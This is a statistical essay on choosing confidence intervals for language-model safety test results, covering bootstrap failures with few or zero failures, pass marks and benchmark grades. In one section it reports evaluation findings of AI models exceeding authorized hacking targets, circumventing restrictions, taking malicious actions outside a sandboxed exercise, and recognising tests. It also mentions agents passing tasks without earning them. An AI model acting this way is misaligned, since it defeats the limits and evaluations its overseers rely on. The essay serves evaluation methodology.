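Clopper–Pearson is the only one of these intervals that guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. Brown and colleagues consider it "wastefully conservative". They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer, and Agresti–Coull for larger ones because its formula is simpler. Clopper–Pearson's wider interval might be worth accepting if a regulator requires guaranteed coverage.

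### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods under conditions meant to resemble language model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They computed intervals at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%, using 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

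Only the Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their nominal coverage on small datasets. The bootstrap and the standard-error interval fell well short, and Clopper–Pearson was too wide. All the methods improved as the datasets grew, but even with 100 questions the 95% standard-error interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. Raising the nominal level would not fix the bootstrap's low coverage, because its intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

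The Beta interval assumes a uniform prior, and the simulation drew the true rates from that same uniform distribution. This guaranteed that its average coverage would be right, so its success in the main experiment is weak evidence of how well it would work for safety scores. The Wilson interval did not have this advantage. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Beta intervals were too wide with little data, but the problem faded quickly as the amount of data increased.

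Also, few safety tests have true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Part of the bootstrap's failure came from datasets with only passes or only failures, where the interval shrinks to a point. With a uniform spread of true rates, this happens in half of all three-question datasets but only 2% of those with 100 questions. In a further experiment with fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, and 3,000 datasets for each, the methods behaved in much the same way. The 95% case is the most relevant here because it corresponds to a 5% failure rate.

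The mix of true rates can change the results considerably. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer and sets its simulated success rates to match real evaluation data, in which the rates fall into two clusters. In its simulations with three runs of each task configuration, the standard-error interval covered the true rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 95%.

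*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared methods for evaluations with 15 to 100 items, using synthetic data that included deliberately difficult cases and random subsets of real benchmark results. The paper recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail rate. The several versions of the bootstrap it tested, including the percentile version, were overconfident nearly everywhere. For the difference between two models' pass/fail results on the same items, no version reached its nominal coverage, even with 100 items.

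Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The running example has 200 prompts, so the warning doesn't apply to the full set, but would apply to each of two categories with fewer than 100 prompts.

Anglin studied text classifiers, whose recall (the share of relevant texts they find) is also an average of zeros and ones. The simulations used 10 to 250 observations and true rates from 50% to 95%. When the true rate was 95%, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached its nominal coverage, and coverage dropped sharply at some sample sizes. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling raised coverage to at least 95% in all the cases shown. For a single rate, this adjustment has no advantage over the Wilson formula unless the software only does bootstraps, but it also works for scores that have no such formula.

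In all of these studies, the Wilson interval is at least as good as the percentile bootstrap for a plain failure rate, and it takes almost no computation. Some evaluators already use it for this reason. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often AI agents pass benchmark tasks without earning the pass, reports Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks are fairly small and many of the rates are close to zero.

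No formula makes up for a small test, though. Anglin calculates that if the true rate is 5% or 95%, it takes 93 observations for an Agresti–Coull interval to extend no more than five points each way, and 314 for it to extend no more than 2.5.

### What the cutoff discards

Converting harm scores to zeros and ones leaves the bootstrap valid but discards information. In the running example, the failure rate and its interval would be the same whether all 12 unsafe responses had a harm score of 7 or all 12 had a score of 10. The conversion also removes the difference between a score of 1 and a score of 6.

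Converting harm scores to pass/fail results discards information, which makes differences between models harder to detect. Suppose the harm scores followed a bell curve, and a new model's scores had the same shape but were slightly higher. With a cutoff that 6% of responses exceed, the pass/fail results would contain only about a quarter of the information about the shift, so 200 labelled responses would detect it about as well as 50 raw scores. Real harm scores don't follow a bell curve, so the fraction will differ. Discarding this information can still be the right choice, because a rise in the average from 1 to 2 may not matter for safety. A tester who cares about seriously harmful responses should count those.

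Moving the cutoff changes the quantity that the test measures. Suppose that five of the 12 unsafe responses scored exactly 7, and that another eight responses scored 6. The tester could then report any of these results from the same data:

| Cutoff for "unsafe" | Unsafe responses | Failure rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 20 | 10.0% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 7 or more | 12 | 6.0% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
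| 8 or more | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |

Each interval is a valid estimate of a different failure rate. The interval for a cutoff of 7 does not account for the possibility that 6 or 8 would have been a better definition of harm. Collecting more prompts would narrow all three intervals but would not make them converge on the same rate.

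## What happens when the test finds few failures or none?

If a test finds no failures, the percentile bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the failure rate. Every response in the data passed, so every response in every resample passes too, and taking more resamples doesn't change the result. The zero-width interval suggests a certainty that the data don't support. Suppose the model in the running example fails on one prompt in 200. A test of 200 prompts would find no failures 37% of the time, and the interval would then exclude the true rate.

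Safety tests often find few failures or none, because developers train models to make failures rare. When there are a few failures, the interval has some width but is still too narrow.

### The ceiling on coverage

Suppose the true failure rate is p, above zero, and the tester draws n independent prompts. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Whenever that happens, the interval misses p. Therefore

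coverage ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so coverage is at most 63.4%. With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, it is at most 63.2%. The two ceilings are nearly equal because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which depends only on the expected number of failures, np. That number is 1 in both cases. The ceiling doesn't reach 95% until a test can expect about three failures. For the running example's 200 prompts, this requires a true rate of about 1.5%:

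| True failure rate | Expected failures in 200 prompts | Chance of seeing none | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| 1.0% | 2 | 13.4% | 86.6% |
| 1.5% | 3 | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| 2.0% | 4 | 1.8% | 98.2% |

Actual coverage can be lower than the ceiling because samples with failures can also give intervals that miss, but this hardly matters at these low failure rates. With p = 1% and n = 100, the only other intervals that miss come from samples with six or more failures, which occur in about one in 2,000 tests. In Anglin's simulations of a classifier with a 5% error rate, the percentile interval's coverage was 38.1% with 10 observations and 66% with 20, close to the ceilings of 40.1% and 64.2%. Simulation noise probably explains the gaps, so the collapse accounts for practically all of the shortfall in coverage.

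The collapse can happen at values other than zero. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares components that sparse autoencoders extract from a language model's internal activity to help interpret it. In one of its examples, the score depends on rare documents. If the sample contains none of them, the estimate is exactly ½ and every resample also gives ½. The paper derives the same ceiling on coverage for this case.

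*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) includes a scheduler that acts at random, whose chance of success at one difficulty level is known to be exactly 1/70, or 1.43%. It had no successes in 256 runs at that level, an outcome with a 2.5% probability. The scheduler always succeeded on the easiest tasks and never at the other sampled levels, so the bootstrap interval for its overall success rate was 25% with zero width, although the true rate must be slightly higher. The Wilson interval for the 256 runs extends to 1.48%, which is just enough to include the true 1.43%.

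### Why other bootstrap intervals don't help

BCa, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, is a popular refinement of the percentile interval. It uses two corrections to choose percentiles other than the 2.5th and 97.5th. One depends on the share of resampled scores below the observed score, and the other on how lopsided the effects of single observations are. But if all the resampled scores are zero, every percentile is zero. The corrections also can't be computed, because no resampled score is below the observed one and no observation differs from the rest. Anglin found that even when BCa can be computed for most samples, its coverage is poor with fewer than 75 observations if the error rate is 5%.

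Standard-error and Student-t intervals also shrink to a single point, because the estimated spread is zero. The same can happen with graded scores. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a language model on fixed prompts by sampling responses from each version and averaging the differences in score. The difference is exactly zero when both versions give the same response, so if an update rarely changes the response, a sample can consist entirely of zeros. A bootstrap or Student-t interval from such a sample would be [0, 0].

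Some intervals have nonzero width even when every observation is zero. One kind is based on the known range of possible scores, and the empirical Bernstein interval combines that range with the observed spread. Both are safe but wide. With no failures in 300 prompts, standard versions give one-sided 95% upper bounds of about 7% and 3%, respectively, although a bound of 1% is achievable.

A similar problem affects comparisons between two models on the same prompts. Suppose an old model fails and a new model passes on four of 200 prompts, and the reverse never happens. If the two models were equally safe, four disagreements would all favour the same model 12.5% of the time. But no resample can favour the old model, and the percentile interval for the improvement is 0.5 to 4.0 points, which seems to show that the new model is safer.

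*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) studies AI systems that check code and scientific results. When all the disagreements are in the same direction, it treats the bootstrap's bound at zero as an artefact and generally reports a different interval. It also simulates the coverage of its percentile intervals and warns that those for rates below about 10% may be too narrow.

### Upper bounds for a zero count

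A better approach is to ask which failure rates would make a clean result surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. This is the "rule of three". After 300 prompts with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

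The Clopper–Pearson interval applies the same idea to any count. For s failures in n prompts, its upper limit U is the rate at which s or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit L is the rate at which s or more would:

Σ (k = 0 to s) C(n, k) U^k (1 − U)^(n − k) = 0.025

Σ (k = s to n) C(n, k) L^k (1 − L)^(n − k) = 0.025

When s is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 1.22% for 300 prompts. This upper limit is higher than the one-sided rule-of-three bound because it has only a 2.5% risk of being too low, instead of 5%. The tester should choose between the two-sided interval and the one-sided bound before seeing the data, because switching from the first to the second after finding no failures can raise the total error rate to as much as 7.5%.

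The prior affects a Bayesian bound more here than in the running example because a clean result contains so little information. With a uniform prior, the distribution of the true failure rate after 300 passes is Beta(1, 301), and its 95th percentile, the upper bound, is 0.99%. With the Jeffreys prior, the bound is 0.64%. If a tester expects the model to resemble a predecessor that failed on 6% of prompts, and gives that expectation the weight of 100 prompts, the prior is Beta(6, 94) and the bound rises to 2.6%.

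| Method, for 0 failures in 300 | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap, any number of resamples | 0% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior, 95th percentile | 0.64% |
| Beta, uniform prior, 95th percentile | 0.99% |
| Rule of three, one-sided | 1.00% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 1.22% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 1.26% |
| Beta, prior from an earlier model, 95th percentile | 2.6% |

The Bayesian bounds in the table are the upper ends of intervals that start at zero. The usual equal-tailed interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, would start slightly above zero, so it would exclude a failure rate of zero even when the test found no failures.

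*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which tests rules for when a language model should decline to answer, uses such bounds to decide whether a rule qualifies. One rule made no errors of one kind in 41 cases and none of another kind in 22. Its one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bounds were 7% and 13%, and it qualified because these were below the maximum error rates of 15% and 50% that the researchers had set. A percentile bootstrap would have put both upper bounds at zero, so the rule would have qualified under any maximum above zero, even with only 22 cases.

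To show that a failure rate is below a limit of 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures. A model whose true rate is half the limit, 0.05%, would produce no failures in 3,000 prompts only 22% of the time. A tester who expects a rate close to the limit should therefore plan for more prompts and allow for a few failures.

### One, two or three failures

The percentile interval stops collapsing once there is a failure to resample, but it doesn't become reliable at once. These are the intervals for 300 prompts:

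| Failures in 300 | Percentile bootstrap | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 1 | 0% to 1.00% | 0.01% to 1.84% |
| 2 | 0% to 1.67% | 0.08% to 2.39% |
| 3 | 0% to 2.33% | 0.21% to 2.89% |

With one failure, both ends of the percentile interval are too low. The failure proves that the rate is above zero, but the interval still includes zero because 37% of resamples omit that failure. The upper end is a bigger problem for safety. It is 1.00%, but a model with a true rate of 1.8% would have one failure or none about 3% of the time.

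### Adding pseudo-counts

When a test finds no failures in 300 trials, Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 0.99%, because the imaginary failure it adds appears in some resamples. This adjustment is most useful for scores that have no interval formula.

Anglin's main example is F1, a common measure of how well a classifier agrees with human labels. It could, for example, measure a judge model that labels responses unsafe. Precision is the share of the judge's "unsafe" labels that are correct, recall is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge catches, and

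F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the judge makes no mistakes on a small set of labelled responses, F1 is 1 in every resample that contains an unsafe response, and the interval again has zero width. Anglin's adjustment adds one imaginary case of each outcome: a correct "unsafe" label, a false alarm, a missed unsafe response and a correct "safe" label. Each resample then has n + 4 cases.

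The simulations used texts of which 10% belonged to the category of interest, with true precision and recall between 50% and 95%. For each combination of precision and recall and each sample size from 30 to 500, Anglin generated 1,000 samples and drew 2,000 resamples from each. The ordinary percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 texts, and its coverage was often below 95% with 100 to 300. The adjusted interval's coverage was almost always at 95%. A sample of 100 texts contains only about ten from the category, and recall is calculated from those ten alone.

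The imaginary cases pull the estimated precision and recall towards 50%. This may be too pessimistic for a judge whose true precision and recall are 99%, which is outside the range Anglin tested.

### Published rates of zero

OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. The test gives a model very hard hacking exercises, with a forbidden shortcut, called a honeypot, planted in the surrounding infrastructure. The launch post (*GPT-6 Astra*) and the system card both describe the test, but neither gives the number of runs.

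OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol legitimately solved the assigned problem in 0.3% of cases in a slightly updated version of the test. At least one run must have succeeded, so there were at least 286 runs, because one success in fewer runs would round to 0.4% or more. If Astra had 286 independent runs, its Clopper–Pearson upper limit would be about 1.3%. Independence is doubtful, however, if many of the runs repeated the same few problems.

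A difference of 48% against 0% would be convincing with 20 runs per model, so the missing run count matters mainly for the claim about Astra alone. With 20 runs, the upper limit on Astra's rate would be 17%.

Another result in the launch post is less convincing even as a comparison. On an internal test of whether models circumvent restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.29% and Astra 0.00%. One circumvention in 339 to 350 runs would give 0.29%, so the whole difference between the models could be a single run. OpenAI's system card has stronger evidence from a related test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denied request in 5% of runs and Astra never did.

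The card gives sample sizes for some other zeros, so readers can calculate the upper limits:

| Test of Astra or its agents | Observed | Clopper–Pearson upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour after misleading hints | 0 in 151 tasks | 2.4% |
| Malicious emails, counted by run | 0 in 100 runs | 3.6% |
| Malicious emails, counted by email | 0 in 16,600 emails | 0.022% |
| False data labels after an explanation of the harm | 0 in 20,000 runs | 0.018% |
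| Flags at the highest severity in simulated coding | 0 in 54,218 tasks | 0.007% |

OpenAI reports the first of these as 0.00%, which suggests far more precision than 151 tasks can give. The two email rows come from the same experiment, in which each of 100 runs included 166 attack emails. If the emails are independent, the upper limit on the failure rate per email is 0.022%. But if some runs are vulnerable to every email and the rest to none, the upper limit is 3.6%.

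These limits account only for sampling noise. The data-label test came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. More runs would not fix this problem.

A result of zero failures also applies only to the situation tested. UK AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI warns that the honeypot result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

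A failure rate measured as zero in one test is sometimes above zero in a second. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without the policy on asking for confirmation and 0.3% with it. The policy was meant to make the model more careful, so it probably didn't cause the disruptions. More likely, the true rate was above zero in both conditions and no disruptions happened to occur in the first test.

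### The 99.9534% estimate

The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, which is a violation rate of 0.0466%, or about 1 in 2,100. The estimate comes from new replies to past conversations, as in OpenAI's later simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card does not give a sample size or an interval for this estimate.

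Estimating the violation rate to four decimal places of a percentage would take about seven billion independent conversations. With 100,000, there would be about 47 violations, and the Wilson interval would run from 0.035% to 0.062%. OpenAI may not have needed more precision, since its main purpose was to check for large regressions before release.

OpenAI calls the figure an "extrapolated prevalence" and does not describe the extrapolation. If it involved weighting conversations to match real traffic, the effective sample would be smaller than the number of conversations. A standard approximation is

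effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each conversation. For example, suppose 1% of traffic concerns sensitive topics, and a tester samples 5,000 sensitive conversations and 5,000 ordinary ones. To match the traffic, each sensitive conversation gets a weight of 0.02 and each ordinary one 1.98. The effective sample size is about 5,100, because the ordinary half has 99% of the weight.

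This approximation ignores where the failures occur, and weighting can also hide a zero count in one group. Suppose the tester finds 233 violations among the sensitive conversations and none among the ordinary ones. The weighted rate is 0.0466%, the same as OpenAI's figure. If the tester resamples each group separately, the bootstrap interval is about 0.041% to 0.052%. But no resample contains a violation from the ordinary group, which amounts to assuming that ordinary conversations never produce one. Zero violations in 5,000 ordinary conversations is compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.074%, and because that group is 99% of traffic, the overall rate could be close to 0.12%. The tester should compute a separate upper limit for any heavily weighted group with no failures.

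### Failures too rare to sample

Even very low failure rates can matter for widely used models because, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, rare harmful outputs will occur when people query models billions of times a day. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million prompts with no failures. The paper's method needs fewer samples because it draws them from unsafe versions of the model, where harmful outputs are more common, and then corrects for the difference.

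Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt, where the randomness comes from how the model generates text. They start with Clopper–Pearson intervals at 99% confidence. In their example, ordinary sampling at a lower randomness setting found no harmful responses, so the lower limit was zero. It would stay at zero however many harmless responses were sampled, because harmless responses can't show that a model is capable of harm.

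One method searches the possible responses directly. A language model assigns a probability to each next word or word fragment, and the product of these is the probability of the complete response. The method guides the search towards responses that a classifier is likely to label harmful, then adds up the exact probabilities of those the classifier does label harmful. Any harmful responses it misses could only add to the total, so the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm as the classifier defines it, even if the search is poorly guided. The bound has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence level.

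A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but a low total doesn't prove the model safe, because the search may have missed unsafe outputs. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and it covers one prompt at a time, whereas a failure rate is an average over a population of prompts.

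## What goes wrong when a cutoff is applied to the finished score?

If a tester turns the finished failure rate into a verdict, such as "pass" below 5%, the share of resamples that pass is a poor guide to how safe the model is. The percentile interval still works, because the tester can apply the cutoff to its two ends, but most other bootstrap summaries of a verdict do not.

In the running example, the observed rate is 6%, so the model fails. A resample passes if it has nine or fewer unsafe responses, which happens 23% of the time. It does not follow that the model has a 23% chance of being safe enough, or that it would pass 23% of the time if the test were repeated. A theorem about coin flips shows why.

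### The coin-flip theorem

Jentsch and Leucht (2014), in *Bootstrapping Sample Quantiles of Discrete Data*, study the median of n flips of a fair coin, with the sides coded as 0 and 1. They define the median as the smallest value with at least half of the data at or below it. The sample median is therefore 0 if at least half of the flips are 0, and 1 otherwise. The true median is 0, since a fair coin gives 0 with probability 1/2.

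If n is odd, the sample median is 0 with probability ½. If n is even, ties count as 0, so the probability is slightly higher:

½ + C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1).

This probability is 52.8% for 200 flips and approaches ½ as the number of flips grows. So the sample median is itself nearly a fair coin flip, and more data doesn't bring it closer to the true median.

A consistent bootstrap would reproduce this behaviour, with a median of 0 in about half of the resamples. Instead, that share tends to a random number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

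1. The observed share of zeros is approximately ½ + Z/(2√n), where Z is a standard normal random number.
2. The share of zeros in a resample is approximately the observed share plus Z\*/(2√n), where Z\* is a new standard normal number for each resample.
3. The resample's median is 0 if its share of zeros is at least ½, which means that Z\* ≥ −Z. With the data held fixed, this has probability Φ(Z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
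4. A continuous random number put through its own cumulative distribution is uniform, so Φ(Z) is uniform between 0 and 1.

The √n cancels in the third step because the sample's distance from an even split and the resampling noise shrink at the same rate as n grows. Their ratio therefore stays random.

Jentsch and Leucht show that the Kolmogorov distance between the resampled medians and the real ones therefore tends to a random number between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼, instead of shrinking to zero. Bühlmann and Yu (2002) had already derived the same uniform limit in *Analyzing Bagging*, although Jentsch and Leucht believed the phenomenon was new to the bootstrap literature. Bagging averages a prediction over many resamples, and the paper's first example is a yes/no cutoff applied to an average, which has the same form as a pass mark.

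### A model exactly at the pass mark

Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 5%, so it should narrowly fail. The same four steps apply, with 5% in place of ½ and a different standard error. Across repeated evaluations, the share of resamples that pass is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, so in about one evaluation in ten at least 90% of the resamples pass.

With 200 prompts, the binomial distribution gives the exact figures:

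| Unsafe responses in the test | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% | Share of resamples that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 12% | 92% or more |
| 7 | 9% | 83% |
| 8 | 11% | 72% |
| 9 | 13% | 59% |
| 10 | 13% | 45% |
| 11 | 12% | 33% |
| 12 | 10% | 23% |
| 13 | 7% | 16% |
| 14 or more | 13% | 10% or less |

For a model that does not meet the standard, at least 92% of resamples would still pass in one evaluation out of eight. The share of resamples that pass is therefore not the probability that the model is safe, which also depends on how common safe models are. Suppose nine out of ten of a developer's models have a failure rate of 6%, and the tenth has a rate of 3%. A test of one of these models finds six unsafe responses in 200. Then 92% of resamples pass, but the probability that the model has the 3% rate is only 44%.

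The share does contain some information. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate is below 5% after six unsafe responses is 88%, close to the 92% share. Biologists have long debated a similar number, the share of resampled datasets that support a given branch of an evolutionary tree. *Weighted bootstrapping* reviews that debate and reports that Efron and colleagues found such shares a reasonable first approximation to confidence levels and gave them a Bayesian interpretation. For a safety verdict, I expect the prior to matter more than this suggests when a developer's earlier models have fallen on one side of the pass mark.

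The share is also a poor estimate of how often a repeated test would give a pass. A model at the pass mark would pass about half of the time, but its share could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The share still varies less than the verdict. Bühlmann and Yu calculate that its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a verdict coded as 0 or 1.

These problems shrink as the true rate moves away from the pass mark. If the pass mark is c standard errors above the true rate, the share of resamples that pass is approximately Φ(c − Z). With c = 3, at least 84% of resamples pass in about 98% of tests. One standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 200 prompts and 0.5 points with 2,000, so a larger test leaves fewer models within a few standard errors of the pass mark, although it doesn't help a model whose true rate is exactly 5%.

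### Why the percentile interval still works

Applying a pass mark to the ends of a percentile interval for the failure rate gives the percentile interval for the verdict, just as taking their logarithms gives the interval for the log failure rate. This works because sorting the resamples by failure rate also sorts them by verdict. It holds for any score that never decreases as the failure rate rises, even one with jumps, as long as the software picks actual resampled values and doesn't average neighbouring ones.

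In the running example, the score's interval runs from 3.0%, which is a pass, to 9.5%, which is a fail, so the interval for the verdict includes both pass and fail.

The interval for the verdict covers the truth at least as often as the interval for the rate, because the verdict interval always contains the true verdict when the rate interval contains the true rate. The verdict interval can also contain the true verdict when the rate interval misses the true rate. With 200 prompts and a true rate of 6.01%, the percentile interval contains the true rate only 90.8% of the time, but the verdict interval contains the true verdict, "fail", 99.4% of the time. Many of the rate intervals that miss 6.01% end between 5% and 6%, which is still high enough to include a fail.

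The coin-flip theorem doesn't contradict this. For a model exactly at the pass mark, the interval leaves out "fail" only if at least 97.5% of resamples pass. The share that pass behaves like a uniform random number, so it is that high only 2.5% of the time. The bootstrap is inconsistent here, but its percentile interval still has the intended coverage.

This coverage has a price, because many tests end without a clear verdict. With 200 prompts, the percentile interval gives these results:

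| Unsafe responses | Verdicts in the interval |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Pass |
| 5 to 16 | Pass and fail |
| 17 or more | Fail |

The same reasoning works for any interval, so a tester can use the more reliable Wilson interval instead. Its upper end for four unsafe responses is 5.03%, so a clear pass would require three or fewer. A model with a true rate of 3% needs about 800 prompts to have an 80% chance of a clear pass, and a model with a true rate of 4% needs about 3,500.

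Some rules are not monotone, such as one that flags a model for refusing either too many or too few borderline requests. Checking only the ends of the interval could then miss a verdict in the middle. The tester should apply the rule to every rate in the interval and report all the resulting verdicts.

### Standard errors, centred intervals and majority verdicts

The standard-error interval does not work for a verdict. If a pass is coded as 0 and a fail as 1, the standard deviation of the resampled verdicts is √(a(1 − a)), where a is the share of resamples that pass. In the running example this is 0.42, so the interval is 1 ± 0.83, or 0.17 to 1.83. It excludes a pass, although 23% of the resamples passed, and 1 is the only value in it that corresponds to a verdict.

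Whatever the data, the interval contains the true verdict only when the observed verdict is correct. The standard deviation of a 0/1 verdict is at most 0.5, so the interval extends at most 0.98 from the observed verdict, and the other verdict is 1 away. For a model with a true rate of 5% and a test of 200 prompts, the interval contains the true verdict 55% of the time.

The basic interval has the same defect. In the running example, the percentiles of the resampled verdicts are 0 and 1, and reflecting them around the observed value of 1 gives an interval from 1 to 2. If the model had passed, the interval could extend at most from −1 to 0. Either way, it can't include the opposite verdict. Near the pass mark, the observed verdict is often wrong, so the method often reflects the percentiles around the wrong value.

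Reporting the most frequent verdict among the resamples doesn't help either. In the table for 200 prompts, most resamples pass if the test found nine or fewer unsafe responses, and most fail if it found ten or more, so the majority verdict always matches the observed verdict.

### Letter grades

A letter grade is a verdict with several cutoffs. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a five-step scale for its AILuminate safety benchmark. The grade depends mostly on a ratio, the system's rate of violating responses divided by that of a reference system. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives these boundaries:

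| Grade | Condition | Violation rate, if the reference rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | Up to 2.5% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 7.5% to 15% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 15% or more |

With a reference rate of 5%, the model in the running example would get a grade of Good. Of its resamples, 76% would get Good, 22% Fair and 2% Very Good. These percentages have the same weakness as the share of passing resamples. The tester can instead convert the Wilson interval of 3.5% to 10.2% into grades, which gives "Good or Fair".

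MLCommons wants a single top-level grade so that people without technical training can decide whether to release or buy a system. A range of grades would still be easy for them to understand, and it would show when two systems with different grades may be equally safe.

Grades for single hazards are much less certain. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five bands to grade systems with and without jailbreaks. Without jailbreaks, each system receives 24 prompts per hazard. Suppose a system and the reference each give two violating responses. The system is graded Good, but one fewer violating response from it would make the grade Very Good, and one more would make it Fair. The Wilson interval for two in 24 is 2.3% to 25.8%, or 0.28 to 3.1 times the reference rate. Even if we treat the reference rate as exact, that range includes every grade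 from Very Good to Poor. The prompts are also not a random sample of each hazard, because the researchers chose them by screening and review.

A low reference rate can also cause problems. For violent crimes, three of the eight systems' 192 responses to prompts without jailbreaks were violating (1.56%), so at least five systems had no violating responses. If the reference system were one of them, the ratio would require division by zero. If it had one violating response, 36% of resamples would leave that response out and also require division by zero.

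The Excellent grade uses an absolute limit of 0.1%, so it doesn't depend on the ratio, but checking it takes a lot of data. Maple and colleagues report that the full AILuminate set has more than 24,000 prompts per language, about half of them in the public practice set. If the other half were spread evenly over the benchmark's twelve hazards, each would have about 1,000 prompts. Even with no violations in 1,000 prompts, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.37%, which is too high to show that the true rate is below 0.1%. For the overall grade, 12 violations in 12,000 prompts would just qualify as Excellent, though the interval would run from 0.05% to 0.17%.

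### Medians of harm scores

A tester could report the median harm score instead of a failure rate. Medians are common for ordered categories. The journal version of Jentsch and Leucht's *Bootstrapping sample quantiles of discrete data* (2016) mentions median customer satisfaction as an example.

A median or other percentile of whole-number scores is a score-level cutoff in another form. The 95th percentile of the harm scores is 6 or lower exactly when at least 95% of responses score 6 or lower, meaning the failure rate is at most 5%. Jentsch and Leucht prove that the coin-flip result applies to discrete percentiles in general. If the share of the population at or below the true percentile exceeds the required level, the probability that the sample percentile is correct approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the share equals that level, the sample percentile is equally likely to be the true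 value or the next possible score.

When a model refuses most harmful requests, the median is the score for a refusal, which is stable but gives little information about safety. The median becomes unstable when an attack works about half the time. Suppose 101 responses have a harm score of 2 and 99 have a score of 6. The median is 2, but if two of the responses changed from 2 to 6, it would jump to 6.

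Percentile intervals for medians do better than this instability suggests. Hesterberg's bootstrap distributions for the median of 15 observations are ragged and look nothing like the true sampling distribution, because the resampled median can only be one of the 15 observed values. Yet he describes the percentile interval as "not bad". Its endpoints are usually the same observations as an exact interval's, or their neighbours.

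A calculation for 15 observations confirms this. The exact 95% interval runs from the 4th smallest observation to the 12th. It misses the true median only if three or fewer observations fall on one side of that median, which happens 3.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval starts at the 2.5th percentile of the resampled medians, which is the smallest observation with at least a 2.5% chance that a resampled median is at or below it. That chance is 0.4% for the 3rd observation and 2.54% for the 4th, so the interval starts at the 4th. By symmetry it ends at the 12th, so the two intervals are identical.

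Another option is to replace the median with the mid-median, which doesn't jump. It is one of the mid-quantiles that Ma, Genton and Parzen (2011) study in *Asymptotic properties of sample quantiles of discrete distributions*. To find it, the analyst takes each possible score and adds the share of responses below it to half the share exactly at it, then joins these points with straight lines and reads off the score at 50%. In the example with 101 responses at 2 and 99 at 6, the point for score 2 is at 25.25% and the point for score 6 is at 75.25%, so the mid-median is 3.98. After two responses change from 2 to 6, it is 4.02.

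When passes are coded as 0 and failures as 1, the mid-median is the failure rate. With more than two possible scores, the straight lines used to calculate the mid-median can meet at a kink. Ma and colleagues show that when the mid-median falls at a kink, its errors follow halves of two normal curves with different widths, and the ordinary bootstrap needs a modification, such as smaller resamples.

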